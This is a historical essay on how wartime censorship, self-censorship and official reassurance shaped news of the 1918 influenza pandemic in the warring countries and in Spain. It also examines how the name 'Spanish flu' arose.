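# Wartime morale, censorship and the suppression of news about the 1918 influenza

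## News control and influenza before the 1918 pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed tens of millions of people. It began in the last year of the First World War, when the warring powers were controlling what their newspapers printed. Many later accounts say that governments hid the epidemic to protect the war effort, and that people died because nobody had warned them. Some of this is well documented, but some of it has very little evidence to support it. These accounts also tend to mix up things that happened for different reasons, such as a censor's ban and a health officer's cheerful statement to reporters. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly what doctors understood about influenza in 1918, and who in each country could stop a newspaper from printing something.

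### The disease and what doctors knew about it

The pandemic came in three waves. The first, in the spring and summer of 1918, was mostly mild. Several Italian doctors argued in print that it was not influenza, and a July article in the British journal *The Lancet* agreed, because the illness was so short and brought so few complications. The second wave, from late August 1918, was far deadlier. Doctors again doubted that it was influenza, this time because the symptoms were so violent. Patients bled from the nose, stomach and intestine, and some physicians first diagnosed dengue, cholera or typhoid. A third wave followed in 1919. The historian John M. Barry, who gives this account in the Institute of Medicine's *The Story of Influenza* (2005), notes that people who had caught the mild form in spring resisted the later waves, which he considers compelling evidence that one virus caused all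 three.

Nobody knows how many people died in the 1918 pandemic. An estimate from the time put the toll at 21 million. The immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet later thought 50 million probable and 100 million possible, and in 2002 Johnson and Mueller estimated 50 to 100 million. Barry wrote in 2005 that every revision had gone upward, but in 2018 Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated about 17 million.

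The disease was a military matter because many of the dead were of fighting age. In the parts of the United States that kept reliable records, more people died between 25 and 29 than in any other five-year age group, and more than twice as many died between 20 and 34 as over 50. In US Army camps, influenza often killed more than 5 percent of the soldiers who caught it, and sometimes more than 10 percent. A death count from a training camp could therefore look like information about the army's strength.

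In 1918 most scientists still mistakenly blamed influenza on a bacterium that the German bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer had identified in 1892, as Tognotti (2013) notes in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*. Researchers did not identify the virus that causes it until 1933. Meanwhile, laboratories made vaccines and sera against Pfeiffer's bacillus and against the bacteria that cause pneumonia. George Whipple, later a Nobel laureate, studied many of them and found no benefit as treatment, though he thought some of the vaccines probably had a little preventive value.

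The mistake also meant that no laboratory could tell a doctor whether the fever in his town was ordinary winter influenza or the disease filling morgues two hundred miles away. An official who announced that the cases were ordinary influenza may have been lying or guessing in good faith, so much of what officials said in 1918 is hard to judge.

The precedent in living memory was the influenza pandemic of 1889 and 1890, which also went around the world in waves. Its third wave seems to have been the most lethal. A doctor who remembered it had grounds to expect influenza to return, perhaps in a worse form after a mild start. Few health authorities had prepared for that. The law seldom required doctors to report influenza cases to the health authority, so in most places no official was counting them when an outbreak began. International warning was also poor. According to Tognotti, the Office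 International d'Hygiène Publique in Paris, a predecessor of the World Health Organization, could play no role in the 1918 pandemic.

Physicians had almost no effective treatment. They tried everything from bleeding to oxygen, but Barry's Institute of Medicine chapter reports a hint of success for only one therapy, transfusing blood from recovered patients. Isolation did help. The town of Gunnison, Colorado, successfully cut itself off from the outside world. American Samoa had no cases, while 22 percent of the population died in Western Samoa, a few miles away. Large cities could not seal themselves off, so many closed schools, churches and theatres and banned crowds, measures that researchers now call non-pharmaceutical interventions. These measures depend on officials admitting early and publicly that there is something to avoid, so controlling the news could lead to deaths in this epidemic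 even though no government was withholding a cure.

### Who could stop a newspaper from printing

All the warring countries set up censorship when they entered the war. Demm (2017), in *Censorship*, compares their systems and finds that each began by protecting military secrets, but soon also held back or toned down anything that might criticise the government, distress the population or weaken its morale.

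In Britain, Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act on 7 August 1914, three days after the country went to war. The act was mostly a framework, to which ministers added about 260 regulations (Hynes 2017, *Defence of the Realm Act (DORA)*). It forbade anyone to spread reports "likely to cause disaffection or alarm" among the forces or civilians, according to the wording quoted by the local news site Mancunian Matters. Until June 1915, military courts tried offenders and could imprison them for life. Civil courts then took over and could impose at most a £100 fine or six months in jail.

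Day to day, editors dealt with the Press Bureau, which sent them confidential instructions known as D notices. These were not binding, but an editor who ignored one risked prosecution under the act. The minister Harold Tennant told the House of Commons that the arrangement concerned naval and military news (Hansard, *British Press Bureau*), and the notices largely support his account. *The Press Bureau, ‘D’ Notices, and Official Control* (Monger, 2021) examines almost all of the 747 notices the Bureau issued. The largest groups dealt with the movements of prominent people and with army and navy matters.

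One of the exceptions resembles the case of an epidemic. In September 1917 the Bureau asked newspapers not to increase people's fear by describing the anxious crowds sheltering from air raids in London's Underground stations. Monger thinks the request stifled discussion of a public safety issue for the sake of morale. His count makes it hard to maintain that the D notices were part of a joint effort by government and press to deceive the public, which is how older historians such as Gerard DeGroot portrayed the whole British system. The count does not show what editors left out on their own initiative.

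French censors had much more power, because they read newspapers before publication. According to EBSCO's *Censorship during World War I*, a law of 5 August 1914 forbade military news, lists of the killed and wounded, and any news "having a troubling influence on the spirit of the army or population." Newspapers submitted their proofs to the Press Bureau in Paris, under the Ministry of War, or to one of some 300 control commissions in the provinces. Printers chiselled the rejected lines off the plate, leaving a blank space on the page. The authorities could suspend a newspaper that disobeyed for up to six months, and Demm counts 56 suspensions in 1917. The worst case was *Le Bonnet rouge*, which took German money. The authorities closed it permanently in July 1917, its editor died in prison a month later, and the state executed one of his colleagues.

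Italy controlled news in much the same way under a decree of 23 May 1915. The Press Office in Rome, which answered to the minister of the interior, sent daily instructions to the prefects, who represented the government in the provinces. Local censors cut material from the pages. The authorities suspended Italian newspapers 103 times in 1917, and a decree of 4 October that year set severe penalties for defeatist propaganda.

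In Germany, military commanders controlled censorship in their own districts. When the Kaiser declared a state of war on 31 July 1914, a Prussian law of siege from 1851 gave each commander executive power, including the power to suspend freedom of speech. The central censorship office in Berlin only advised the commanders, although it and other authorities had produced about 2,000 press regulations by the end of 1916. Commanders could ban newspapers, but Altenhöner (2014) writes in *Press/Journalism (Germany)* that they did so less often than historians once assumed and relied more on warnings. In February 1917, the Berlin command reprimanded the city's press 1,000 times.

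Two documents show how German censorship rules changed in the first hundred days of the war. In a memorandum of August 1914, translated by German History in Documents and Images as *Censorship Guidelines (I) (1914)*, the military authorities justified secrecy by the danger of betraying troop movements. They said nobody could list in advance everything that editors would have to withhold, and left the rest to the editors' "circumspection and tact". By November, the War Ministry had issued a supplement, *Censorship Guidelines (II) (1914)* in the same collection, with five principles, none of which concerned health. It asked newspapers to protect the impression of national unity and to strengthen confidence in the Chancellor and the generals.

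The United States, which entered the war in April 1917, had no general censorship of newspapers before publication. President Woodrow Wilson's government created the Committee on Public Information under the journalist George Creel, who issued eighteen paragraphs of voluntary rules, all about military affairs. Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, which set penalties of up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000 for obstructing recruitment and for false reports made with intent to interfere with the armed forces. It also let the Postmaster General refuse to carry offending publications. The Sedition Act of May 1918 extended the same penalties to "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the government, and to criticism of the army or of the sale of war bonds. Demm estimates that about 2,000 people were prosecuted during the war, which he finds surprisingly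 few given the zeal of the informers. Under the wording of these acts, printing an accurate count of influenza deaths was no obvious offence, though an editor who blamed the Army for those deaths had more reason to worry.

Neither the American voluntary rules nor the German supplement mentioned health, and the French law covered disease only through its catch-all about the public's spirit. In practice, though, Demm lists deaths from epidemics, under the same heading as battle casualties, among the subjects that censors usually suppressed or minimised. In his example from before the pandemic, cholera killed 20,000 men in the Italian army in 1915, and the public did not learn the scale of the deaths. Censors who wanted to keep influenza out of the papers in 1918 therefore needed no new powers.

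### Morale and the Liberty Loan

Morale, the willingness of soldiers and civilians to go on with the war, counted as a military resource because households supplied the recruits, the factory labour and much of the money. According to Altenhöner, German leaders believed from the start that the people's morale would help decide the war. The British politician David Lloyd George reportedly said, "If people really knew, the war would be stopped tomorrow." Austrian censors confiscated letters to soldiers that mentioned hunger at home, to protect morale at the front.

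Silence may not have protected morale. Altenhöner observes that censoring reports of bread shortages did not relieve them, and that discontent over food grew anyway. In the summer of 1918 the German authorities kept quiet about one defeat after another. When they suddenly announced in October that Germany had to ask for an armistice, the shock turned a military crisis into a crisis of the monarchy. An epidemic resembles the bread shortages more than the defeats, because readers could check newspaper reports against what was happening in their own street.

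In the United States the most visible test of civilian morale was the Liberty Loan, bonds that the federal government sold to the public to pay for the war. The Treasury ran four mass drives before the armistice. It sold bonds for as little as fifty dollars and gave each district a quota. Volunteers went door to door, and towns staged rallies and parades. Refusing to buy could be dangerous. Demm describes schoolchildren who sold war bonds, used a questionnaire to test the loyalty of people unwilling to buy, and then had to report them to the authorities. A city's failure to meet its quota was public. The fourth drive, for six billion dollars, opened on 28 September 1918, the day of Philadelphia's parade, when the second wave of influenza had already reached East Coast cities.

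### Four kinds of suppression

Writers on 1918 use "suppression" to mean at least four different things. To tell them apart, suppose forty soldiers die of influenza in one week at an army camp outside a small town.

Formal censorship is a ban, cut or delay that an authority imposes on a publication. For example, a censor might strike the number of deaths in a town from the proof of its newspaper. Historians can often establish that formal censorship occurred, because censors wrote down their instructions.

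Self-censorship means that an editor, doctor or official holds back news without being ordered to, out of fear, loyalty or habit. An editor might drop a story, for example, because he thinks the parents of soldiers have enough to bear. This is much harder to prove than official censorship, since a missing story may only mean that the editor had not heard about the deaths. It can also be hard to distinguish an order from a choice. When American censors doubted a cable from abroad, they passed it to the newspapers with a request not to publish, and Demm reports that all of them complied. Some doctors had their own reasons to approve of silence. *Service and Silence* (1915), an unsigned editorial for the medical profession, sympathised with generals who did not want newspapers judging their decisions, because doctors would hate to see their own technical judgments argued over in print. The editorial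 was about battlefield news, but doctors with that attitude were unlikely to go to the newspapers about an outbreak.

Official reassurance means public statements that play down a danger, whether or not the speaker believes them. For example, a town's health officer might tell reporters that a nearby camp has ordinary influenza and that the worst is over. Given the state of medical knowledge, he may well believe this, but readers are misled as much as if he were lying.

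Subordination to the war means accepting a known health risk, or refusing a health measure, because the war effort ranks higher. The camp doctor asks for a halt to all transfers, but the commander, who has read all his reports, sends three thousand men by train anyway because the front needs them. This does not require secrecy, since the trains would still leave even if the newspaper reported the forty deaths on its front page.

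## The first wave and the name "Spanish flu", to July 1918

In 1917, British army doctors published two papers about an illness that may have been an early form of the 1918 influenza. In the first, John Hammond, William Rolland and Thomas Shore reported post-mortems on 156 consecutive patients who had died of disease at a hospital base in France in February and early March. They found purulent bronchitis, an infection that fills the airways with pus, in 71 of the bodies, or 45.5 percent. The faces of the dead were often blue, and patients usually died on the fifth or sixth day. In the second paper, Adolphe Abrahams, Herbert French and their colleagues reported scores of similar cases at Aldershot in southern England, about half of them fatal. They noted a "peculiar heliotrope cyanosis of the face", a lilac colour caused by lack of oxygen. Doctors saw the same colour on patients dying of influenza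 in the autumn of 1918.

Gill and Oxford (2026), in *The 'Spanish' influenza pandemic*, traced many of these patients through the War Office archives. They believe the illness was an early version of the 1918 virus that could not yet spread easily between people. They also looked at the British hospitals in Rouen, a hundred miles away, where they could establish the cause of death for 154 soldiers who died between October 1916 and May 1917. They count 63 of these who might have had the same disease. The deaths came in two peaks with none in between, which they take as a sign of an epidemic. But they classified the cases themselves a century later, and the winter was so cold that lung disease would have been common anyway. Better evidence comes from Abrahams and French, who had seen both illnesses by October 1918 and judged them fundamentally the same. Only preserved tissue could prove it.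 Gill and Oxford know of glass slides made by a doctor at the base, but nobody can yet open them without destroying the samples.

The censor removed the hospital's name from the title of the first paper, so readers of *The Lancet* learned only that the hospital was somewhere "in France". It was at Etaples, on the Channel coast, where the British Army kept its largest ammunition depot, reinforcement camp and group of hospitals. According to Gill and Oxford, the censor kept the word "Etaples" out of the press until 1918. After the war, the editor of the British official medical history complained that doctors had published few papers during it, and blamed "general military policy". All of this is documented formal censorship, and at Etaples its purpose was to hide a base.

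The rest of Gill and Oxford's argument about the censor is inference, and they have no order or letter to support it. Sir John Rose Bradford, the army's consulting physician, had organised the research at Etaples. Gill and Oxford suggest that he avoided asking whether the disease was influenza partly because he knew what the censor would think of it. They also think he probably saw similar cases on his tours of other hospitals and kept quiet, since a published comparison would have revealed how many men were dying at each base.

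The two papers count against part of this suggestion. Hammond's team blamed the disease on Pfeiffer's bacillus, the supposed cause of influenza, and the Aldershot doctors conjectured that it "starts as an influenzal infection". Evidently a British army doctor could mention influenza in a medical journal in 1917. Neither group warned that a pandemic might be coming, but Gill and Oxford themselves give two medical reasons that would be enough to explain this without censorship. Many doctors doubted that influenza was a separate disease, and this illness did not spread through the population as quickly as they expected influenza to.

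The War Office in London demanded a medical report on one of the dead, Private Walter Scott, which it very rarely did for a soldier who had died of disease. Scott had seemed to be recovering at Etaples when he relapsed, turned blue and died on 15 February 1917. The archives contain no explanation for the demand.

Gill and Oxford think an early warning could have saved lives, because bacteria that invaded the damaged lungs caused most of the deaths and doctors already had vaccines against some of them. Sir Almroth Wright, who ran an army laboratory in nearby Boulogne, had vaccinated South African miners against pneumonia before the war and reported a death rate five times higher among the unvaccinated. His team could have made vaccine in bulk if the army had asked. This view of the vaccine is generous, since Whipple found that the vaccines of 1918 had little preventive value.

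### Where the pandemic began

Researchers still dispute where people first caught the virus. The historian Alfred Crosby proposed that the pandemic started in the United States in the spring of 1918. John Barry developed the idea, citing a country doctor's report of influenza in Kansas. Gill and Oxford object that the doctor saw only a handful of cases and that no pathologist examined them. They also cite the epidemiologist Daniel Olson, whose team found an earlier outbreak in New York City, in the winter of 1917 to 1918, in which the victims were unusually young, as in the pandemic. Olson suggested that troop movements might have brought the virus from Europe.

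American troops were sailing the other way, but Gill and Oxford suggest that medical staff could have carried the virus. Doctors and nurses recruited through Harvard University staffed one of the hospitals at Etaples on six-month contracts, and several of them left for New York in the weeks when Hammond's team was doing its post-mortems. The dates fit, but nobody knows whether any of them were infected.

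The historian Mark Humphries argued in 2014 that some of the 96,000 Chinese labourers who worked behind the British and French lines may have brought the disease from China. Gill and Oxford reply that the labourers seemed not to have been exposed to it before they arrived in France. They think that the virus's genes came together in wild birds in China, but that the first human infection happened in northern France in 1916. Spain is not among the main candidates, and the review *A year of terror and a century of reflection* still treats the origin as a mystery.

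### The armies in spring 1918

The Centro de Estudios Andaluces, a research centre in Andalusia, dates the first report of the pandemic to 4 March 1918, at Camp Funston, an army training camp in Kansas. The United States had 85,000 soldiers in France that month and 1.2 million six months later, and influenza crossed the Atlantic with them. By April doctors were recording cases in France, Britain and Germany. British soldiers called the illness "Flanders flu" and German soldiers *Flandern-Fieber*, after the battlefield where both sides were falling ill.

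The first wave infected very many people, but the death rate stayed within the normal range for influenza, according to *Pathogenesis of the 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus*. Its main effect on armies was to leave large numbers of men unfit for a few days. Generals had a military reason to hide this from the enemy, apart from any worry about morale at home.

The armies did not publicize their outbreaks. French military doctors called the disease *maladie onze*, "disease eleven", according to Popular Science's *How the deadly worldwide pandemic, the Spanish Flu, got its name*. German doctors called it "pseudo-influenza". Gill and Oxford found that in May a senior British physician in charge of an army hospital in France still wrote of "so-called 'influenza'". The French code name suggests secrecy, but the German and British terms may only mean that doctors were unsure of the diagnosis.

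It is harder to establish what the censors kept out of newspapers that spring. *A year of terror and a century of reflection* states that many news agencies were barred from writing about the epidemic. This claim is probably too broad, since the press rules of the warring countries hardly mentioned health. A French censor could still have cut a story about sick soldiers as military news, but to prove that one did, a historian would need the instruction or a page with a blank where the story had been.

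### From a Madrid epidemic to "Spanish influenza"

*El Liberal* was probably the first Spanish newspaper to cover the epidemic, on 21 May 1918. *Epidemic Expressions* (Davis, 2009) traces the Spanish press coverage day by day. *El Liberal*'s short article described "the fashionable illness", a mild epidemic that kept patients in bed for three or four days, threatened to kill the doctors with overwork and was emptying the stages of Madrid's theatres. The next day *ABC* ran the headline "Benign epidemic" and reported that nobody had died so far. It advised readers to avoid the disease by not eating fruit or raw vegetables, and passed on a theory that it came from the digging for the city's first underground railway. On 23 May a Dr Eleizegui wrote on the front page of *Heraldo de Madrid* that he was stressing how mild the illness was to calm the public.

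News of the epidemic sounded more alarming abroad. A news agency wire from Spain to England reported "a strange form of disease of epidemic character". Otago Daily Times' *Mysterious Malady in Spain* (1918) printed a cable sent from Madrid on 28 May, which reported that 40 percent of the population was sick. Railways, factories, schools and theatres were short of staff, many had closed, and the king and several ministers were ill. A second cable, sent on 31 May and printed in New Zealand as Dominion's *Spain Ravaged by Epidemic* (1918), reported hundreds of thousands of victims and said two hundred doctors were ill. Readers in wartime New Zealand learned a good deal about the sickness in Spain because Spain was neutral and Allied censors had little reason to hide its troubles.

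King Alfonso XIII's illness made the story more attractive to foreign editors. His court called the illness "entirely benign", but Euro Weekly News (2020) argues that the announcement itself drew attention to it. The Spanish parliament postponed a debate because three leading politicians were sick. Readers in Paris, who knew little about influenza in the French trenches, learned in early June that two-thirds of Madrid's people had fallen ill.

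In less than a month, "Spanish" changed in British newspapers from a description of where the epidemic was to part of the disease's name. In a dispatch of 2 June headed "The Spanish Epidemic", the Madrid correspondent of *The Times* reported more than 100,000 victims of an unknown disease "clearly of a gripal character", meaning that it resembled influenza. About three weeks later, the newspaper remarked that everyone now thought of the disease as "Spanish" influenza. Three days after that, it carried an advertisement for Formamint tablets, which supposedly prevented "Spanish influenza". By October the US Public Health Service was using the name for a pamphlet, reprinted as *Bulletin of Spanish Influenza* (1918), which included the question of whether the disease came from Spain.

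British doctors were less alarmed than the newspapers. *Imagining pandemics now, and then* says that the *British Medical Journal* called the dispatches from Madrid "alarmist". A summary of the journal's 8 June editorial, *The Epidemic in Spain* (1918), gives a reported 700 deaths in ten days and adds that the disease must kill very few of its victims if there were as many cases as people claimed. Judging by the first wave, this inference was correct.

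Spaniards had their own names for the disease. The most popular was the Soldier of Naples, after a catchy song in *La canción del olvido*, a light opera that had opened in Madrid in March. On 21 May, *El Liberal* joked that if the epidemic went on, there would be nobody left to sing it. Newspapers also wrote of the "three-day fever". The bacteriologist Antonio Ruiz Falcó preferred *trancazo*, roughly "a blow with a club", which he considered the proper Castilian word for influenza. Snopes' *How Did ‘Spanish Flu’ Get Its Name?* (2020) reports that some people called it the "French flu" and claimed that French tourists had brought it to Madrid. Trilla and colleagues (2008), in *The 1918 "Spanish flu" in Spain*, also think that the disease most likely came from France, but perhaps with Spanish and Portuguese migrant workers travelling by train.

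Davis finds that the Spanish press used the label "Spanish" only in reports about the epidemic in other countries. A writer in Madrid objected to the name in a letter published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He had been surprised to learn that other countries had the disease too and were calling it the "Spanish grip". "And wherefore Spanish?" he asked, insisting that "this epidemic was not born in Spain". Most accounts date the letter to October 1918, although Snopes gives 1 October 1919. Either way, the name had stuck in London months earlier.

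### How free the Spanish press was

Spain had no army at the front, but its government still censored newspapers. Lillo (2026), in *Press/Journalism (Spain)*, describes how officials resumed reading them before publication during the strikes of 1916 and 1917. Editors left blank columns to show readers where text had been removed, until the government banned the blanks too. In August 1917 the government suspended some newspapers, and journalists who needed the income grew more careful about what they wrote. During the last year of the war, officials imposed pre-publication censorship only occasionally, often in a single area, to contain local conflicts.

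Foreign governments also paid for favourable coverage of the war. According to Lillo, *ABC* received regular German subsidies, while France and Britain supported other newspapers. Nobody has shown that this money affected the coverage of influenza, and neither side had an obvious reason to influence reports about sick actors and postal workers.

On 8 July the official gazette, Gaceta de Madrid (1918), published a law against espionage. The law let ministers ban any news they considered harmful to Spain's neutrality or security, and censor material connected directly or indirectly with the war. Article 3 punished anyone who, in connection with events abroad, spread news that might seriously alarm Spaniards. A prosecutor could have tried to stretch that to cover a frightening report about influenza in France. Del Valle, a historian of Spanish press regulation, considers the power to censor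 in advance the most far-reaching part of the law.

The press protested almost unanimously, though Lillo writes that there were no exceptions. On 6 July the newspaper *El Debate* called the bill extremely dangerous in the editorial *Libres de todo freno* (1918), but *Diario Universal*, owned by the Liberal leader Count Romanones, defended it the same day. The law came too late to explain the name "Spanish flu". *El Liberal* had printed its first story seven weeks earlier, and *The Times* had said in late June that "Spanish" influenza was the common term.

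In May and June the press was therefore free to cover the epidemic, and did so. Doctors argued about the diagnosis in the daily papers. Gustavo Pittaluga, a malaria expert, denied that the disease was influenza, while the physician Gregorio Marañón insisted that it was and accused doctors who disagreed of confusing the public. On 7 June Ruiz Falcó announced in *El Sol* that he had found Pfeiffer's bacillus. Coverage then fell sharply without any official order, because the disease was mild and now seemed to have a cause.

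Officials in Madrid sought to keep the public calm. On 29 May *ABC* remarked that the laboratories and the health board never stopped talking about benign and almost harmless microbes. This reassurance was largely accurate in May, but it taught people to expect a harmless illness, and Davis argues that this made the second wave harder for them to understand. The Royal Academy of Medicine had opened its influenza debates to the public during the first wave, but was holding them in private by the second.

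### Why Spain got the name

According to the usual explanation, the warring countries hid their influenza and Spain did not, so readers assumed that the disease came from Spain. Part of this explanation is well supported. On 29 June, Spain's inspector general of health, Martín Salazar, told the Royal Academy of Medicine that he had received no reports of a similar disease elsewhere in Europe, although influenza had been in France for weeks at least. The surprise in the Madrid letter also suggests that this news had not reached Spain. Spanish newspapers were poorly placed to find out for themselves. They had long relied for foreign news on the French agency Havas and its Spanish subsidiary Fabra, and during the war they also used Reuters in Britain and Wolff in Germany. Havas, Reuters and Wolff all worked from countries at war.

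Still, censorship cannot explain all of Salazar's ignorance. By late June *The Times* was writing freely about influenza, and a health official in Madrid could in principle have read it. He may have been waiting for an official notice from abroad, but no international body could send one.

None of this proves that censorship produced the name. Madrid may have had the first outbreak that was both large and easy to report. It spread across the capital within days, theatres closed and the king fell ill. Soldiers with a three-day fever in camps behind the front were a much smaller story, even without censorship. If London and Paris had no comparable civilian outbreak before late May, their censors had nothing on that scale to hide.

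People also tend to name influenza after foreigners, with or without censorship. Long before 1918, Russians called it "Chinese catarrh", Germans the "Russian pest" and Italians the "German disease". During the 1918 pandemic it was "Brazilian flu" in Senegal and "German flu" in Brazil. Some foreign name was likely to catch on, and Spain was the foreign country in the news in June 1918.

*The Spanish flu and the fiction literature* (Vázquez-Espinosa, Laganà and Vazquez, 2020) reports that French journalists first wrote of the "American flu". The usual reason given for the change to "Spanish flu" is that France did not want to offend an ally. If so, French newspapers were able to discuss the disease before they called it Spanish, and the name came partly from diplomacy as well as censorship. A dated newspaper article would strengthen the claim.

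Dated records could settle much of this. Censors' instructions from Paris, London and Berlin for April and May would show whether anyone ordered newspapers to leave out influenza before the Madrid story broke. Weekly figures for deaths and absence from work would show whether those cities had an outbreak worth reporting. Newspapers in other neutral countries, such as Switzerland and the Netherlands, would also help if their reporters did not depend entirely on agencies in the warring states. Censorship would better explain why British and French readers heard about Spain first if these newspapers reported large outbreaks in France or Germany before 21 May. If they found nothing much to report until the Madrid outbreak, its timing would be enough to explain the name.

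## What Britain, France, Germany and Italy told their publics, June to November 1918

British newspapers reported influenza from the beginning, and by the end of October 1918 they were printing the number of deaths every week. An analysis in *Prospect* found a handful of mentions of Spanish flu in the British Newspaper Archive for May, more for June and a great many for July. In *Regulating the 1918–19 Pandemic*, Honigsbaum (2013) counted 17 articles on influenza in *The Times* in June and July, and 93 in October and November. The *Daily Mail* ran 21 and 29 in the same periods, but many of its summer articles were only a paragraph or two long. By late October the epidemic shared the top of page three with the war.

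Lord Northcliffe owned both papers and controlled perhaps 40 percent of the English newspaper market. He had also been the government's director of overseas propaganda since February 1918. If loyal editors had agreed to keep quiet about influenza, his would probably have been among them.

### What British newspapers printed

On 6 June the *Daily Mail*'s medical correspondent asked whether influenza was coming. He told readers not to dread it, but warned in the next sentence that its complications could be very serious. He advised them to spend time outdoors, avoid chills and stay cheerful. On 24 June, with outbreaks across London, the *Daily Mail* told anyone who felt ill to go to bed at once, because trying to "carry on" would only spread the infection.

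The next day, Arthur Newsholme briefed the *Mail* on the record. He was chief medical officer of the Local Government Board, which was responsible for public health in England and Wales. He said that the epidemic was milder than the one of 1889 to 1892, that general isolation was impracticable, and that patients should stay in bed and keep away from others for four or five days. He also said there were outbreaks in France, Germany and Spain. So in June 1918 a senior health official could tell a mass-market newspaper that there was influenza in France, Britain's main ally.

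*The Times* was more cheerful. Its medical correspondent wrote on 25 June that the man in the street had "cheerfully anticipated" the disease's arrival. But he also blamed malnutrition and war-weariness for its spread, and wondered whether a German experiment in germ warfare had started it. An editor concerned only with morale would probably not have told readers they were underfed and tired of the war.

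The papers began reporting the second wave in early October. On 3 October *The Times* reported that Glasgow's medical officer of health had recorded 66 deaths from influenza and 65 from pneumonia. By the 15th the reported deaths had risen to 450, and the city's death rate was the highest in twenty years. Alarming cables also came from the empire, and on 10 October *The Times* reported about 14,000 cases in Cape Town. Later in the month both Northcliffe papers began printing the official weekly death returns, one of which showed 4,482 influenza deaths in England and Wales in seven days. On 28 October the *Mail* reported that 1,400 London police and 1,000 telephone operators were off sick, information that might have been useful to German intelligence.

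The rise in the number of articles is weak evidence by itself, because far more people were dying. About 64 percent of Britain's estimated 228,000 influenza deaths came in the last three months of 1918. More importantly, newspapers printed the figures and attacked officials while the war was still being fought. On 22 October *The Times* published the public memorandum on precautions that Newsholme had finally issued. The next day it remarked that it would have been better to lock the stable door before the horse escaped, and on 28 October it demanded that somebody be made answerable for the nation's health.

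Some doctors thought the press printed too much. A correspondent complained to the *British Medical Journal* that newspapers were "banking up as many dark clouds as possible to upset our breakfasts". But a London medical officer wrote in the Wellcome Library's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health and Public Analyst* for 1918 that the press had informed people so promptly that handbills were unnecessary.

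### What they left out

Lloyd George, the prime minister, caught influenza on a visit to Manchester on 12 September. He spent ten days in bed in the town hall, and his valet later said that at one point it had been "touch and go". The *Manchester Guardian* reported that he had caught a severe chill in a downpour. Lloyd George had told its editor, C. P. Scott, the year before that the war would stop if people really knew about it. *The Times* held back several bulletins from the prime minister's doctor and waited until 18 September to report that he was recovering. Nobody seems to have ordered this. Honigsbaum attributes it to the doctor and friendly newspaper owners, which makes it self-censorship. The case is unusually well documented because the editors had the news in front of them.

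Honigsbaum also writes that military censors stopped news of sickness in the army in France. He cites no order, but the claim is plausible. Military doctors were worried by August. A more virulent influenza appeared in the Allied lines that month, and the War Office, the Army Medical Service and the Medical Research Committee exchanged confidential letters about a possible second wave. On 21 September the troopship *Olympic* docked at Southampton with many sick aboard. A nearby isolation hospital took in 119 severe cases, and 41 of them died. Few such incidents reached the newspapers, "whether by accident or design", as Honigsbaum puts it.

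Two days after the Armistice, a member of Parliament asked for a table comparing army and civilian deaths from influenza and pneumonia over the previous three months. The minister replied that he had already given all the army figures available that day, and refused a special inquiry (Hansard, 1918). The timing is consistent with a wartime policy of withholding such figures, but one answer in November is not enough to prove that the policy existed.

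The two missing subjects, the prime minister's health and the army's sick list, were close to those that the Press Bureau's notices mostly covered. By contrast, the *Mail* could report that 300 factory girls were sick in Bermondsey. The *Glasgow Herald* could report that a thousand German prisoners were sick at a camp in Hampshire, and that some of the guards had caught the illness too.

### Why British doctors told people not to be afraid

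Officials and medical correspondents in Britain kept telling the public to stay calm, even when they reported bad news. On 11 October the *Mail* quoted Newsholme's hopeful view that the worst might be over. Hansard records that on 28 October the President of the Local Government Board told the House of Commons that deaths were rising considerably, but happily not as much as in Vienna and Paris. *Parliament and the Profession* (1918), in *The Hospital*, repeated the comparison for doctors. On 31 October, after 4,482 deaths had been reported, the medical correspondent of *The Times* called fear "the mother of infection" and described alarmists and defeatists as allies of the epidemic.

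Honigsbaum thinks wartime propaganda explains much of this. Newspapers had spent four years encouraging readers to hate and dread Germany, while telling them to bear danger without complaint. Fear of influenza threatened that self-control, so writers treated resistance to the disease as part of resistance to the enemy. He has good evidence about the language they used, and "defeatist" certainly came from the war.

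But doctors had a medical reason to discourage fear. They believed it made people easier to infect. Honigsbaum himself quotes a 1902 medical pamphlet that recommended keeping one's mind easy as one of the best ways to prevent influenza. On 21 December 1918, almost six weeks after the Armistice, the *Manchester Guardian* printed a doctor's letter calling terror "a big ally of influenza". British doctors would probably have given much the same advice in peacetime.

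The reassurance seems not to have worked very well. The pacifist Caroline Playne, who kept a diary of the public mood, recorded a general sense of dread on 26 October. Four days later the *Manchester Guardian*'s London correspondent described crowds besieging surgeries and chemists' shops, and people avoiding theatres and cinemas. He thought Londoners were talking more about influenza than about peace. Nankivell (1922), a medical officer of health in the London suburb of Hornsey, gave a different account more than three years later. *The Influenza of 1918-1919* said that such an epidemic would have caused universal dismay and panic in peacetime, but that a country busy winning a war had hardly noticed it.

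### Newsholme's case for putting the war first

The best-known British example of putting the war first is a memorandum on influenza that Newsholme did not issue. *The flu that wasn't Spanish* (2018) reports that he had prepared plans for a return of the epidemic but cancelled them in August because of the requirements of the war. On 13 November, at a discussion on influenza at the Royal Society of Medicine in London, he said he had considered issuing a memorandum in the summer but decided against it because there were "national circumstances in which the major duty is to 'carry on'".

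He used the phrase in November, two days after the Armistice, to defend his own decision to colleagues who thought he should have done more. Later accounts sometimes make it sound like advice to the public, but in June he had advised *Daily Mail* readers to go to bed, and the paper had specifically warned people not to carry on.

Honigsbaum (2024) reports in *Influenza* that Newsholme gave a different kind of reason at the same meeting, saying he knew of no public health measure that could resist pandemic influenza. Quarantine might work against cholera or plague, but influenza spread too fast and nobody was sure how. He had long been sceptical. As a medical officer in Brighton he had seen sanitary reforms make little difference to respiratory disease, and he did not trust the claims of laboratory researchers.

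How much blame the war deserves depends on Newsholme's main reason for shelving the memorandum. If he thought it was useless, he would have offered the public little more in peacetime. If he thought it might save lives but shelved it to avoid disrupting war work, the decision was much worse. Historians have found support for the more charitable reading. Bresalier argues that confusion about the identity of the disease left Newsholme with little confidence in prevention, so he deferred to military doctors, who were better equipped to study it. Eyler points to the Board's reduced authority and lack of staff. Its medical department had one medical officer, four assistants and twenty inspectors, according to a Commons answer of 30 October recorded in Hansard.

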